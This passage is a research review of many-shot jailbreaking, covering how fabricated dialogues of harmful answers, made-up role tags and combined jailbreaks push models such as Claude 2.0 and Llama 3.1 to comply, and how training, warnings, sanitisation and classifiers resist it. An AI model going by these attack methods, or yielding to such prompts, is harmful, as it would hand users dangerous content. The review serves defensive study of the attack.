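Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They tested small open models, all of which favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling a base model that the coin was biased had little effect, but showing it flips helped. Three flips improved the estimates considerably, though some error remained even after 100. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the error to poor priors rather than faulty updating. They claim that the models' predictions behave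 as if Bayesian, and explicitly don't claim that the models are Bayesian internally.

In one experiment, the coin landed heads 75% of the time in the first 50 flips and 25% of the time in the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, did not match the models' estimates well. A version that multiplied the weight of earlier flips by a constant below one at each new flip came closer. The best-fitting constant was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its chat version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

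At those values, earlier flips lose their influence quickly. With a constant of 0.47, all the flips in the prompt together count for at most about two recent ones. With 0.91, the highest value for any model, the limit is about 11. If jailbreak examples faded this quickly, the hundredth would add almost nothing to the total. Yet Bigelow and colleagues found that the answers of the same Llama 3.1 8B Instruct kept shifting over dozens of examples.

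The switch of coins may explain the difference. A model that detects the switch can predict better by ignoring older flips, whereas the examples in a jailbreak all point the same way. The two studies also discounted evidence differently. One reduced an example's weight as newer ones arrived, while the other made total evidence grow more slowly as the number of examples rose. Only the second discount lets evidence keep accumulating over hundreds of examples.

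Gupta and colleagues also checked whether attention determines how much each flip affects the model's estimate. The amount of attention that Llama 3.1 8B gave to a block of flips barely correlated with the accuracy of its estimate. This is some evidence against explanations in which attention weights act as weights on the evidence. It doesn't rule out the toy model of Anil and colleagues, in which only one head matters.

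Newer results suggest that the errors change with model size. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 coin flips, one per turn, and compared their predictions with the Bayesian estimate. Most models adjusted their predictions in the right direction, and larger models separated the differently biased coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often made predictions near 0 or 100% that the flips didn't justify. This overconfidence could make larger models comply after fewer examples, as they did in the Claude 2.0 family, though models have no reason to refuse to predict a coin flip.

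## Training models to resist

Models learn to refuse in post-training, so an obvious remedy for many-shot jailbreaking is to do more of it or to include the attack in it. Anil and colleagues tried both on Claude 2.0 models. Training made harmful answers less likely when the prompt held few or no examples, but further examples still raised their probability about as quickly as before. In the power law, the intercept rose and the exponent barely changed. Later work on Meta's Llama models reported much better results, including a curve that stayed nearly flat as examples were added.

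### More of the usual training

Anil and colleagues first asked whether developers could fix the weakness by using more data and computation in their existing methods. They tested a model at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which used ordinary conversations, and fitted a power law at each point. They tracked insults through both stages and deception through reinforcement learning.

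The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers rose as training continued, so the model became less likely to give them without examples. But adding examples still lowered the NLL about as fast as before, and the researchers saw no significant change in the floor, K. The usual training produced neither a lower exponent nor a higher floor, either of which could have given lasting protection.

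The researchers mistakenly wrote in one figure caption that training decreases the intercept. The main text and the plots show it rising, and the same caption describes harmful answers becoming less likely when the prompt contains no examples, which means a higher intercept.

Part of the rise during reinforcement learning could have been an artefact of temperature. A model scores each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Dividing the scores by a temperature below one concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, while a temperature above one spreads it out. Reinforcement learning can have much the same effect as changing the temperature. If it concentrated probability on the model's most likely wording, a prewritten insult would become less probable even if the model was no less likely to insult people.

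To check whether training had mainly sharpened the probabilities, the researchers measured the NLL of the insults on Claude 2.0 at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. If it had, a higher temperature should have undone most of the rise in the intercept. The best setting, 1.3, lowered the intercept only slightly compared with the increase during reinforcement learning, so sharpening was not the main cause. The check doesn't rule out other changes in style, which could also make a prewritten answer less probable.

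### Training on the attack itself

In adversarial training, researchers look for inputs that make a model misbehave, train it to respond properly to them, and repeat. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as the basic defence against jailbreaks but "not a silver bullet", and notes that the equivalent problem in image recognition has remained largely unsolved for a decade.

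Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on many-shot prompts with 1 to 10 examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which makes eight combinations. They always trained the model to give a harmless answer. They wanted the model to behave well whatever the prompt contained and keep its ability to use long prompts. Training ran for up to about 1.07 billion tokens, and the tests used up to 30 examples.

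The intercept for harmful answers rose again, and the exponent stayed largely the same. Before this training, examples of harmless answers made another harmless answer more likely, but by the end they no longer did. In the researchers' view, the model had learned what harmless answers look like, so it learned nothing new from further examples of them but could still learn from examples of harmful ones.

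"Many-shot Jailbreaking" then tested reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through that stage. Many-shot prompts of up to 10 examples replaced the usual harmlessness prompts in the training mix. The model was still susceptible to the attack, and the preference model penalised the harmful answers that resulted. After 200 steps, the intercept was higher and the exponent had not fallen. Varying the share of many-shot prompts, up to half the mix, made no qualitative difference.

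In this experiment, the prewritten harmless answers also became less likely. Anil and colleagues suggested that the other conversations in the training mix had moved the model's replies away from the style of the test answers. This shift could also explain part of the rise in the intercept for harmful answers, so that rise may overstate how much more reluctant the model became.

The unchanged exponent also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers reported NLL curves for these experiments, not harmful response rates, and the NLL of a long answer can fall simply because the model picks up the wording of the examples. A model could therefore produce a falling curve even if it complied no more often after 30 examples than after one. The experiments are good evidence that the examples still influenced the trained models, but they don't show how often those models would have given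 a harmful answer.

Anil and colleagues concluded that none of their training methods offered long-term protection. They did not rule out a qualitatively different method working, but they expected that one without unwanted side effects would be hard to find.

### Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3

Meta reported a better outcome a few months after Anthropic announced the attack. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fine-tuned its models on prompts containing demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, followed by safe responses. This greatly reduced the rate of unsafe answers, "effectively neutralizing" longer attacks, even those with 256 examples. The training had little or no effect on how often the models refused harmless requests or on most measures of helpfulness.

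Meta's test used an invented chat history of unsafe requests and answers, followed by a final request unrelated to them. Meta also ran a second test with long documents containing information someone could misuse. On both tests, the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, gave fewer unsafe answers than two unnamed competing systems. It also wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than one of them, but more than the other.

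The description of Meta's test is brief and doesn't include fitted curves, so readers can't tell whether the exponent fell or the intercept rose far enough to cover 256 examples. Using a final request unrelated to the examples may also have made the test easier to pass, since the attack on Claude 2.0 failed when every example came from a single category unrelated to the final request. The difficulty of Meta's test depends on how varied its examples were.

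Results from outside Meta are more mixed. Kim and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models resisted 512 harmful examples better than the base model did, but became more vulnerable after 512 safe ones. The training may have taught the models to recognise harmful examples without making their refusals more reliable in long prompts generally.

*LongSafety* (2024) introduces a fine-tuning dataset meant to make models safer with long inputs in general, and tests it on models from the Llama, Qwen and InternLM families. Its primary measure is the rate of safe responses, which could improve through either a higher intercept or a lower exponent. These have very different consequences as prompts get longer.

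### A nearly flat curve on a small model

The clearest evidence that training can change the exponent comes from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, by Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (Panickssery also worked on the Anthropic study). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks in which the "assistant" either answered 8 to 49 harmful questions or insulted the user 8 to 65 times. Each attack ended with an appropriate reply, which was the only part the model was trained to produce.

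The remaining conversations, which included everyday and scientific discussions and a few number sequences for the model to continue, were meant to preserve normal behaviour. Half of the attacks used the standard role tags, and the other half used made-up tags, which an attacker would need if a service removed the standard ones from users' messages.

The researchers tested the model with up to 48 examples. Two sets of test questions came from the same sources as the training attacks but were not used in training, and two sets of harmful requests came from other sources. The table gives the slope of each line on a plot of the logarithm of the NLL per token. The published intercepts and end points are consistent with each slope being the change per doubling of the number of examples. A negative slope means that more examples make the harmful answer more likely.

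| Test questions | Before training, made-up tags | After training, made-up tags | After training, standard tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training source | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, second source | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Harmful requests, third source | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Insults, training source | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The margins of error are ±0.001 or ±0.002. With standard tags, the slope for insults before training was also −0.013, and the slopes for the harmful requests were steeper than those in the first column.

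Training therefore removed the downward slope on three of the four sets and reversed it on some, so that a long run of harmful answers from the second source made another one slightly less likely. The intercepts with made-up tags changed little, staying at 0.37 for insults and going from 0.05 to 0.10 for the first set of harmful requests. These results are roughly the opposite of those on Claude 2.0.

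The downward slope remained only on harmful requests from a source the model had trained on, where it fell by about two-fifths with made-up tags. This is odd because overfitting to the training questions would have produced the best results on familiar material.

Ackerman and Panickssery also checked the model's actual answers, which makes their evidence more direct than an NLL curve alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each of 100 answers per set was appropriate. With standard tags and the longest prompts, Claude's ratings were:

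| Test questions | Examples | Appropriate before training | Appropriate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, training source | 48 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 48 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 28 | 79% | 96% |
| Insults, training source | 48 | 4% | 100% |

GPT-4 Turbo's ratings were within three percentage points of these. On the first set, the trained model did as well with 48 examples as with none, so its few remaining failures probably had little to do with the attack. But 100 answers are too few to rule out a failure rate of a few per cent, which would matter if an attacker could try many times.

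These "before" figures also complicate Meta's account. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct belongs to the family Meta had fine-tuned against this attack, yet with 48 examples it gave inappropriate answers to nearly half the requests in one set and insulted the user almost every time. Meta's training may have worked less well on the smallest model in the family, or may not have carried over to the kinds of examples Ackerman and Panickssery used.

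### Side effects

A model could resist the attack by refusing everything or by ignoring all examples. Ackerman and Panickssery tested for the first possibility with 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound harmful. After training, the model refused significantly fewer of the harmless requests and at least as many of the harmful ones as before.

To test whether training a model to resist the attack had damaged its in-context learning, the researchers gave it up to 64 examples of a code in which ones and zeros became "odds" and "evens", with no instructions. The trained model learned the code as well as the original did, but this was only one simple task. The training data had also included number sequences, so it may have protected this kind of learning better than others.

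The trained model kept its score on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, but its style changed. In long harmless conversations, the judges, Claude and GPT-4 Turbo, tended to prefer the original model's replies when they saw both. When they rated replies separately on a varied set of real conversations, Claude rated 88% of the trained model's replies appropriate, down from 93% for the original, and GPT-4 Turbo rated 69% appropriate, down from 78%. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a real decline of that size. The researchers suspected that more varied harmless training data would solve the problem.

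The researchers also tried two other ways of training the model. In one, the model learned to predict both the fake assistant's harmful replies and the proper reply at the end. This was meant to sharpen the distinction between a real assistant turn and an imitation inside the user's message. It flattened the curves very well, and the model's answers looked good in tests. But they rejected the method as too dangerous because it might also teach the model to behave badly.

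The other approach was meant to help the model tell who was really speaking. During fine-tuning, the researchers added one vector to the model's internal activity for user text and another for assistant text. They tried several kinds of vector at many strengths and layers, and none reliably did better than fine-tuning alone. They then trained the model on exercises that required it to read the vectors. It could do these perfectly, but this did not help it refuse many-shot attacks.

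### When the defence might fail

On the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still negative, so enough examples should break the defence. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that this would take roughly 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens. They got this figure by extending the trained model's line until the average NLL per token reached 1.0, their estimated threshold for harmful answers.

The estimate is very rough. With the rounded figures in their table, the fitted line reaches 1.0 at about 550 examples. Starting from the measured value at 48 examples instead gives about 320. The margin of error on the slope alone means the first figure could be anywhere from about 200 to more than 2,000.

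The threshold is even less certain. The researchers based it partly on the original model's answers after four examples, when about 94% of the answers were appropriate. But the share was about the same with no examples, so the inappropriate answers don't mark the point where the attack begins to work. With made-up tags and 48 examples, the original model's NLL was below 1.0, yet the model hardly ever gave a harmful answer. If the trained model's NLL could safely fall to that level too, the limit on the same line would be more than 10,000 examples.

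The researchers gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, which would be too short to reach the projected failure point. However, Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. A prompt of 256 examples would fit easily, so researchers could test this projection directly.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is prompt length. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested almost entirely within the range they had trained on. A model might learn to resist attacks of the lengths used in its training but fail on longer ones. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledged that longer attacks might behave differently, but argued against it because the slopes in the Anthropic study stayed the same into the hundreds of examples. However, the models in those long tests had not been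 trained on many-shot attacks, so they had no learned resistance to lose on longer prompts.

Length probably isn't the whole explanation, though. If Claude had learned to resist only up to the length it trained on, its curve should have been nearly flat up to 10 examples and steeper after that. Anil and colleagues don't describe such a bend, and they report that the exponent stayed about the same.

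Theory also suggests that short training attacks can help against longer ones. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied a different attack, which adds a string of specially chosen tokens to the end of a harmful request. For a simplified transformer, they proved a bound on the error that depends on

√(M_test) / M_train

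where M_test is the number of corrupted examples in the attack and M_train is the number in each training attack. To keep this ratio constant against an attack 100 times as long, a developer would need training attacks only 10 times as long. In experiments on five open models, training on strings of 20 tokens cut the success of attacks with strings of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

This is only an analogy for many-shot jailbreaking, because a string of odd tokens is not evidence about how an assistant behaves, and the proof limits how much the attacker can alter each corrupted example. Still, the ratio keeps growing if the training length stays fixed, so the theory offers no protection against attacks of unlimited length. Latent adversarial training, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists among the more advanced methods, might depend less on prompt length because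 it searches for harmful changes in a model's internal activity instead of its input.

The two studies also measured NLL differently. Anil and colleagues used the total for each answer, and Ackerman and Panickssery used the average per token. For an answer of T tokens,

ln(NLL / T) = ln NLL − ln T

so dividing by length moves the line down but doesn't change its steepness. Across a set of answers, totals give more weight to long answers, which could alter the average slope somewhat. It is hard to see how this could turn a falling line into a flat one, especially as the insults in the Llama tests came from the Anthropic study's own data.

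The amount of training doesn't explain the disagreement either. Ackerman and Panickssery's 4,000 conversations were limited to 8,192 tokens each, so the whole set contained at most about 33 million tokens, less than a thirtieth of what Anil and colleagues used for their longest fine-tuning run.

The content of the training is a more likely explanation for the disagreement. Llama may have learned from the made-up tags a general rule that a dialogue pasted into a user's message is not its own past behaviour, which would make the number of examples irrelevant. Llama had also completed its post-training, probably including Meta's defence against this attack, whereas the Claude model in the reinforcement learning experiment had not yet reached that stage. Training the same Llama model on attacks of up to 10 examples and testing it on 48 would show how much of the disagreement comes from length.

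### What a higher intercept is worth

Even if training only raises the intercept, that might be enough for a product with a limited context window. The attacker can use at most W/t examples, where W is the size of the window and t is the number of tokens per example. With K set to zero, keeping the NLL at or above a safe level L for every prompt that fits requires

C ≥ L (W/t)^α

Each doubling of the window therefore multiplies the required C by 2^α.

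In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to keep the chance of compliance below 1%. If the negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures only whether the model complies, it must stay above 4.6. Each example in the prompt takes 340 tokens, as in the harmful requests put to Claude 2.0.

| Context window | Examples that fit | C needed if α = 0.7 | C needed if α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 11 | 25 | 11 |
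| 128,000 tokens | 376 | 292 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 2,941 | about 1,230 | 75 |

For the smallest window and the lower exponent, a C of 11 means the model complies about once in 60,000 attempts after one example, which seems achievable. For a million tokens and the higher exponent, it would have to comply about once in 10^535 attempts, and no training process could reliably produce or verify a rate that low. Raising the intercept therefore made more sense for the windows of early 2023 than it does for current ones, unless training also lowers the exponent or raises the floor.

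A developer could shorten the context window instead, but Anil and colleagues considered this undesirable because it makes the model less useful. They also found that an attacker can lower the intercept again by combining many-shot prompts with some other jailbreaks. A defence that only just covers the full window against many-shot prompts alone can therefore fail against a combined attack.

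## Defences applied when the model is used

Developers can also defend a model without retraining it. They can change the text it receives, let it reason for longer, or have a second model check its inputs and answers. Anthropic had more success with changes to the prompt than with training. In one test on Claude 2.0, adding a short warning before and after the prompt cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%.

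### Limiting the context window

According to Anthropic, the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely would be to limit the context window. The limit would have to be very low, because 32 of the harmful example exchanges used on Claude 2.0 take up only about 11,000 tokens and were enough to get harmful answers to 18% of deception requests. A 4,000-token window holds about 11 of these exchanges, too few to have much effect.

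With a window that small, users could no longer give the model a whole book or a large program at once. They would also lose much of the benefit of legitimate examples. Anil and colleagues cite several studies of ordinary tasks in which the gains from adding examples often levelled off only after a great many.

Some behaviours need so few examples that no practical limit would prevent them. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct almost never insulted users without examples in the prompt. With four examples of insults in the prompt, their two judges rated only 58% of the model's answers appropriate.

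### Warnings and prepended refusals

Anil and colleagues tested two defences that add text to the prompt, using Claude 2.0 and attacks with 8 to 205 examples. One, which Wei and colleagues had devised for short attacks, places harmful questions with refusals at the start of the prompt. Anil and colleagues used 20 such questions, with refusals that Claude 2.0 wrote and they checked by hand.

The other addition was a warning in plain language. A paragraph before the attack said that the coming question might be a trick or might be harmless, and that the model should think before answering and was free to refuse. A one-sentence reminder after the final request said to answer only if doing so fitted the model's principles.

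Against attacks with 205 examples, the 20 refusals reduced the success rate only from 61% to 54%, while the warning reduced it to 2%. Shorter attacks showed a similar pattern. The judge can't reliably measure a rate as low as 2%, but the drop from 61% is far too large to be a measurement error.

The main text refers to questions from the deception category, but an appendix describes 256 questions from all the harmful categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% here is much closer to the main experiment's average across the four categories than to its result for deception. In that experiment, 205 examples produced harmful answers to 59% of requests on average and to 73% of deception requests.

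Anil and colleagues left the study of any drawbacks for ordinary users to future work. A warning that makes a model suspicious of every question could lead it to refuse harmless ones, and these results don't show how often that would happen. In its announcement, Anthropic attributes a drop in the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% to a technique that both classifies and modifies prompts, whereas the paper describes only the added text. The difference matters because a service that warned the model only about suspicious prompts would affect far fewer harmless conversations.

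### Why a few sentences can outweigh 205 examples

The weak effect of the refusals is roughly what one would expect if each refusal cancelled one example of compliance. In that case, 20 refusals would leave the equivalent of 185 examples. Interpolation between the average rates for 128 and 205 examples suggests that this would lower the success rate by about three percentage points. The actual drop was seven points, which would correspond to each refusal cancelling about two examples, though sampling error could explain the difference. Anil and colleagues noted that adding more refusals might help, but considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the length of each attack.

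The number of examples can't explain the warning's effect. Without any defence, Claude 2.0 had an average harmful response rate of 2% with 16 examples, so a warning of a few sentences offset the effect of nearly 190 more examples.

A warning can do this if it changes what the examples are evidence of. Telling the model that someone may be trying to trick it provides another explanation for a long dialogue full of harmful answers, so the dialogue becomes weaker evidence about the assistant. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that bad advice lost its effect when it was labelled as a bad example. Post-training has also taught the model to follow instructions, so a direct request to be careful may influence it more than a demonstration of careful behaviour.

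Position may also matter, since the reminder came right before the model's answer. Chen and colleagues tested this by inserting one harmful question, answered with a refusal, at different points in a 32-example attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Position of the refusal | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal added | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% |
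| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

One refusal at the end also lowered the HarmBench success rate far more than the ten safety examples in their version of Wei and colleagues' defence, which left it at 55.0%. However, moving the refusal to the end also puts it between the harmful request and the model's reply. The model may partly be continuing the exchange that ended in a refusal instead of returning to the harmful request.

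Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and their defence by comparing examples in a prompt to steps of training. They recorded the model's internal activity for the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful examples. The activity moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts to the region typical of harmless ones. They approximate this shift as

shift ≈ −(η/N) (J g₁ + J g₂ + … + J g_N)

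where N is the number of examples, gᵢ is the gradient that training on example i would use, J converts a change in the model's weights into a change in its activity, and η is the step size. In their view, a refusal contributes a shift in the opposite direction. They argue that this shift is unusually strong because safety training has taught the model to respond to many different harmful requests in much the same way.

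This explanation doesn't account for the table. The order of the terms doesn't affect their sum, so a refusal should work equally well in any position. The formula also divides by N, so it is an average, and adding more examples of the same kind would not increase it.

A preference for recent text fits the results better. In the coin-flip experiments by Gupta and colleagues, the same Llama model gave recent flips far more weight than earlier ones. The influence of harmful examples can't fade as quickly as that of those flips, but even a milder preference would favour a refusal or reminder at the end. Anil and colleagues always used the opening warning and the closing reminder together, so their results can't show how much of the improvement came from the reminder's position.

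The single refusal also lowered the success rate of many-shot prompts on HarmBench for other models, from 39.5% to 3.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% for GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test on four models, including Llama and Qwen, the success rate stayed at or below 4.2% as the number of examples rose from 32 to 256. If the refusal worked by cancelling individual examples, it would have weakened over that range.

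The side effects Chen and colleagues report are small. Llama's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and the extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a 64-example prompt. The rate of wrongful refusals hardly changed for Llama, but on one of two tests it doubled for Qwen, from 1.6% to 3.2%. The same refusal also reduced the success rate of two other kinds of attack, which build up over a conversation, to 0% on all four main models. Without it, one of those attacks had succeeded on every AdvBench request against GPT-4o. Such complete protection with such small side effects needs independent confirmation, especially because it is so unusual to place the refusal after the user's question.

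### Removing role tags

A service that hosts a model can delete the special "user" and "assistant" tags from the text users submit (input sanitisation). An attacker then has to mark the speakers in some other way. Ackerman and Panickssery simulated this by replacing the standard tags with random but plausible ones. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to be appropriate when Llama had none of the additional training that the researchers also tested.

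| Test questions | Examples | Standard tags | Made-up tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first source | 48 | 56% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 48 | 71% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 28 | 79% | 100% |
| Insults | 48 | 4% | 27% |

Removing the tags almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model still insulted users most of the time. Of the two judges, GPT-4 Turbo was more lenient about the insults than Claude and rated 46% of the answers appropriate. With only four examples of insults, removing the tags made no clear difference. The share of answers rated appropriate fell from 58% to 49% with Claude as judge and rose from 58% to 60% with GPT-4 Turbo.

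The defence's success on harmful requests may not carry over to stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model sometimes could not work out what the unfamiliar tags meant, so it failed to follow the pattern. Claude 2.0 could handle changed tags because it soon identified the speakers from the conversation itself.

Sanitisation nevertheless takes little compute, and it combined well with fine-tuning. With both defences, the judges rated at least 96% of answers appropriate on every set of questions, both with 4 examples and with the longest prompts. But the developer of a downloadable model can't rely on sanitisation, because whoever runs the model decides how to format the input.

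### Adding harmless examples only when needed

A service can also counter harmful examples in a prompt by adding harmless ones. In the two-mode model of Zhang and colleagues, harmless examples lower the odds of the harmful mode. The researchers preferred adding examples to deleting suspicious ones, because deletion could damage a legitimate prompt and stop the language model from learning from it.

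However, adding harmless examples to every prompt can worsen a model's general performance. Eight examples reduced the average score of the open model Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on a set of standard tests from 79.1 to 76.8. Its score on MathVista, which combines mathematics with images, fell from 79.0 to 75.6.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small detector to estimate the risk of each input on a scale from 0 to 1. The system leaves low-risk inputs unchanged and refuses high-risk ones. When the score falls between two thresholds, it adds five harmless examples just before the final request. The researchers chose the thresholds by training the system to balance answering harmless questions usefully against refusing harmful ones.

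This table shows results for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, using attacks with altered images.

| Defence | Attack success | Average score on ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.65% | 72.1 |
| Refusals added to every prompt | 42.99% | 71.6 |
| Harmless examples added to every prompt | 38.10% | 70.3 |
| Harmless examples or refusal, depending on risk | 25.61% | 71.5 |

The detector put about three-quarters of the harmful inputs in the uncertain range and nearly all the rest in the high-risk range. The researchers then switched off each part of the defence in turn. Adding harmless examples had a larger effect than refusing high-risk inputs, reducing the success rate to 34.89% rather than 46.79%. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the complete defence kept the average score at 78.9. It increased response times by between 9% and 18% across the five models tested.

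A success rate of 25.61% is still high, especially for attacks with only eight examples. Five harmless examples might do little against hundreds of harmful ones if their influence depends roughly on their number, though their position near the end could help. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the defence is weaker when the harmful examples cover varied topics. The defence also depends on the detector. When attacks targeted both the detector and the model, success rose to 46.80%, two-thirds of the way back to the undefended rate. A more robust detector reduced it to 40.79%.

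### Giving the model more time to reason

The many-shot tests that Zaremba and colleagues ran on o1-preview and o1-mini show how far longer reasoning can protect a model. The tests covered three settings:

- Mathematics, using addition, multiplication and competition-style problems. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.
- Requests for help with misuse, in their original wording and in a reworded version.
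- A set of OpenAI's own rules, chosen because it is clear when a model has broken them.

On mathematics tasks, the success of an attack of any fixed length tended towards zero as the models did more reasoning, although a little reasoning initially made the "times seven" attack more successful. The researchers report the same general trend on other tasks with clear rules.

In the mathematical tests, the prompt told the models to ignore the passage that contained the attack, an advantage they wouldn't have against an ordinary jailbreak. This instruction resembles the warning that protected Claude 2.0, so the tests show how well reasoning helps a model follow a warning it has been given. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker may write the whole message, and the model has to recognise the attack by itself.

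That may be one reason why extra reasoning didn't noticeably help with the reworded misuse requests, though Zaremba and colleagues blame vague rules. They say that to respond safely under attack, a model must be able to tell the parts of its input apart, have clear rules about what is allowed, know those rules, and be able to apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that reasoning helps a model apply the rules but can't make up for vague ones.

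Longer reasoning also made the models harder for people to attack. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get a prohibited answer from o1-preview at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. Unlike an added warning, more reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too, although it uses more computation on every request. Attackers can also try to make the model reason less. In tests with 64 examples, o1-preview resisted this much better than o1-mini. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a service can watch for unusually short reasoning.

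There is little published evidence on newer models. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at their default settings, using text attacks strengthened by automated optimisation. As the number of harmful examples increased from 0 to 12, the attack success rate rose from 10.8% to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% for Gemini. Examples can therefore still have a large effect on much newer models, but these rates are not comparable with those for plain many-shot prompts, and the researchers did not vary reasoning time. No published study appears to have repeated OpenAI's many-shot tests on a recent model at several levels of reasoning.

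### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A separate classifier only has to decide whether a text is harmful, while the model it protects has to continue a dialogue in which a long run of harmful answers makes another one more likely. If the classifier reads the input, every added example gives it more harmful text to detect, so a longer attack may be easier to catch. If it reads only the output, it classifies the answer without the examples.

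Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested such a system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it blocked content related to chemical weapons. The classifiers resisted a varied set of jailbreaks held back for testing, including kinds of attack that were new to them. On 5,000 ordinary conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the system also increased the computation required by 23.7%. In a public challenge, participants found one "universal" jailbreak, a strategy that works across many requests.

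*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a successor that needs 40 times less computation than the paper's baseline, a classifier that examines whole exchanges. It refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This is good evidence that the system resists universal jailbreaks, but an attack that got full answers to only some of the questions would not have counted as a success.

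Part of the saving comes from probes, small classifiers that use the protected model's internal activity as input. The model computes that activity anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In a two-stage system, a classifier that needs little computation checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. On exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a probe combined with a small external classifier could be more robust than that classifier alone, with a hundredth of the computation.

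Probes and external classifiers also tend to make different mistakes, so a system that combines them can catch more attacks than either would alone. Suppose two classifiers each miss 5% of attacks and either can block an answer. If their errors are independent, both miss only 0.25% of attacks, but if they always miss the same attacks, the system still misses 5%.

A probe reads the protected model's internal activity, so it is less independent of that model than an external classifier is. Chen and colleagues found that harmful examples moved the model's internal activity towards the region typical of harmless prompts. A probe that relied on the same features could therefore become less accurate with more examples. Reading the activity while the model writes its answer might avoid this, but that would need testing on many-shot prompts.

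Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. The team at Google DeepMind developed new designs that handled longer inputs, and tested them on requests related to cyberattacks. To work well across different kinds of conversation, the probes also needed more varied training data. Pairing probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy while using little compute, and Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini.

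These systems protect only against the content they are trained to detect. A classifier for chemical weapons won't stop a model from insulting users or helping with fraud. Developers can train classifiers for more topics, but the line between harmful and harmless content is often less clear there, and each added classifier wrongly blocks some harmless requests. The main published results combine many kinds of attack, so they can't show whether a classifier misses more harmful answers as a many-shot prompt grows from a few examples to several hundred.

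## Whether trained refusal is only a prior

One argument about many-shot jailbreaking concludes that refusal training can never hold against a long enough prompt. It has three premises:

1. Post-training lowers the starting probability of harmful behaviour but doesn't change how fast examples restore it.
2. The examples work as evidence about which behaviour the prompt calls for.
3. This evidence accumulates without limit.

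If all three are true, enough examples will defeat any trained refusal, and training can only change how many it takes.

The claim that refusal is a prior has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that examples can outweigh refusal. Claude 2.0 did give harmful answers to more than half of the requests in three of the four categories after 205 examples. The strong reading is that refusal is only a prior, so training sets a starting probability but does not change how the model interprets examples. If that is right, better training could only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs.

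### What post-training changed in small models

The two main training studies have conflicting results on whether training can slow the effect of further examples. Training barely changed the exponent on Claude 2.0, but Ackerman and Panickssery got nearly flat curves on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Arora and colleagues instead returned to the small models they had trained from scratch on symbols from five random sources, which let them choose exactly what to suppress.

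These models had up to 16 layers and 114 million parameters. Those with only one or two layers never learned to use the sequences in a prompt to predict the next symbol better, so the researchers left them out of their averages.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on text from one source, which represented approved behaviour. The other four sources represented behaviour a developer wants to suppress. The amount of fine-tuning text ranged from 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes through the original training data. The researchers then prompted the models with sequences from each source to see how fast examples brought the suppressed behaviour back.

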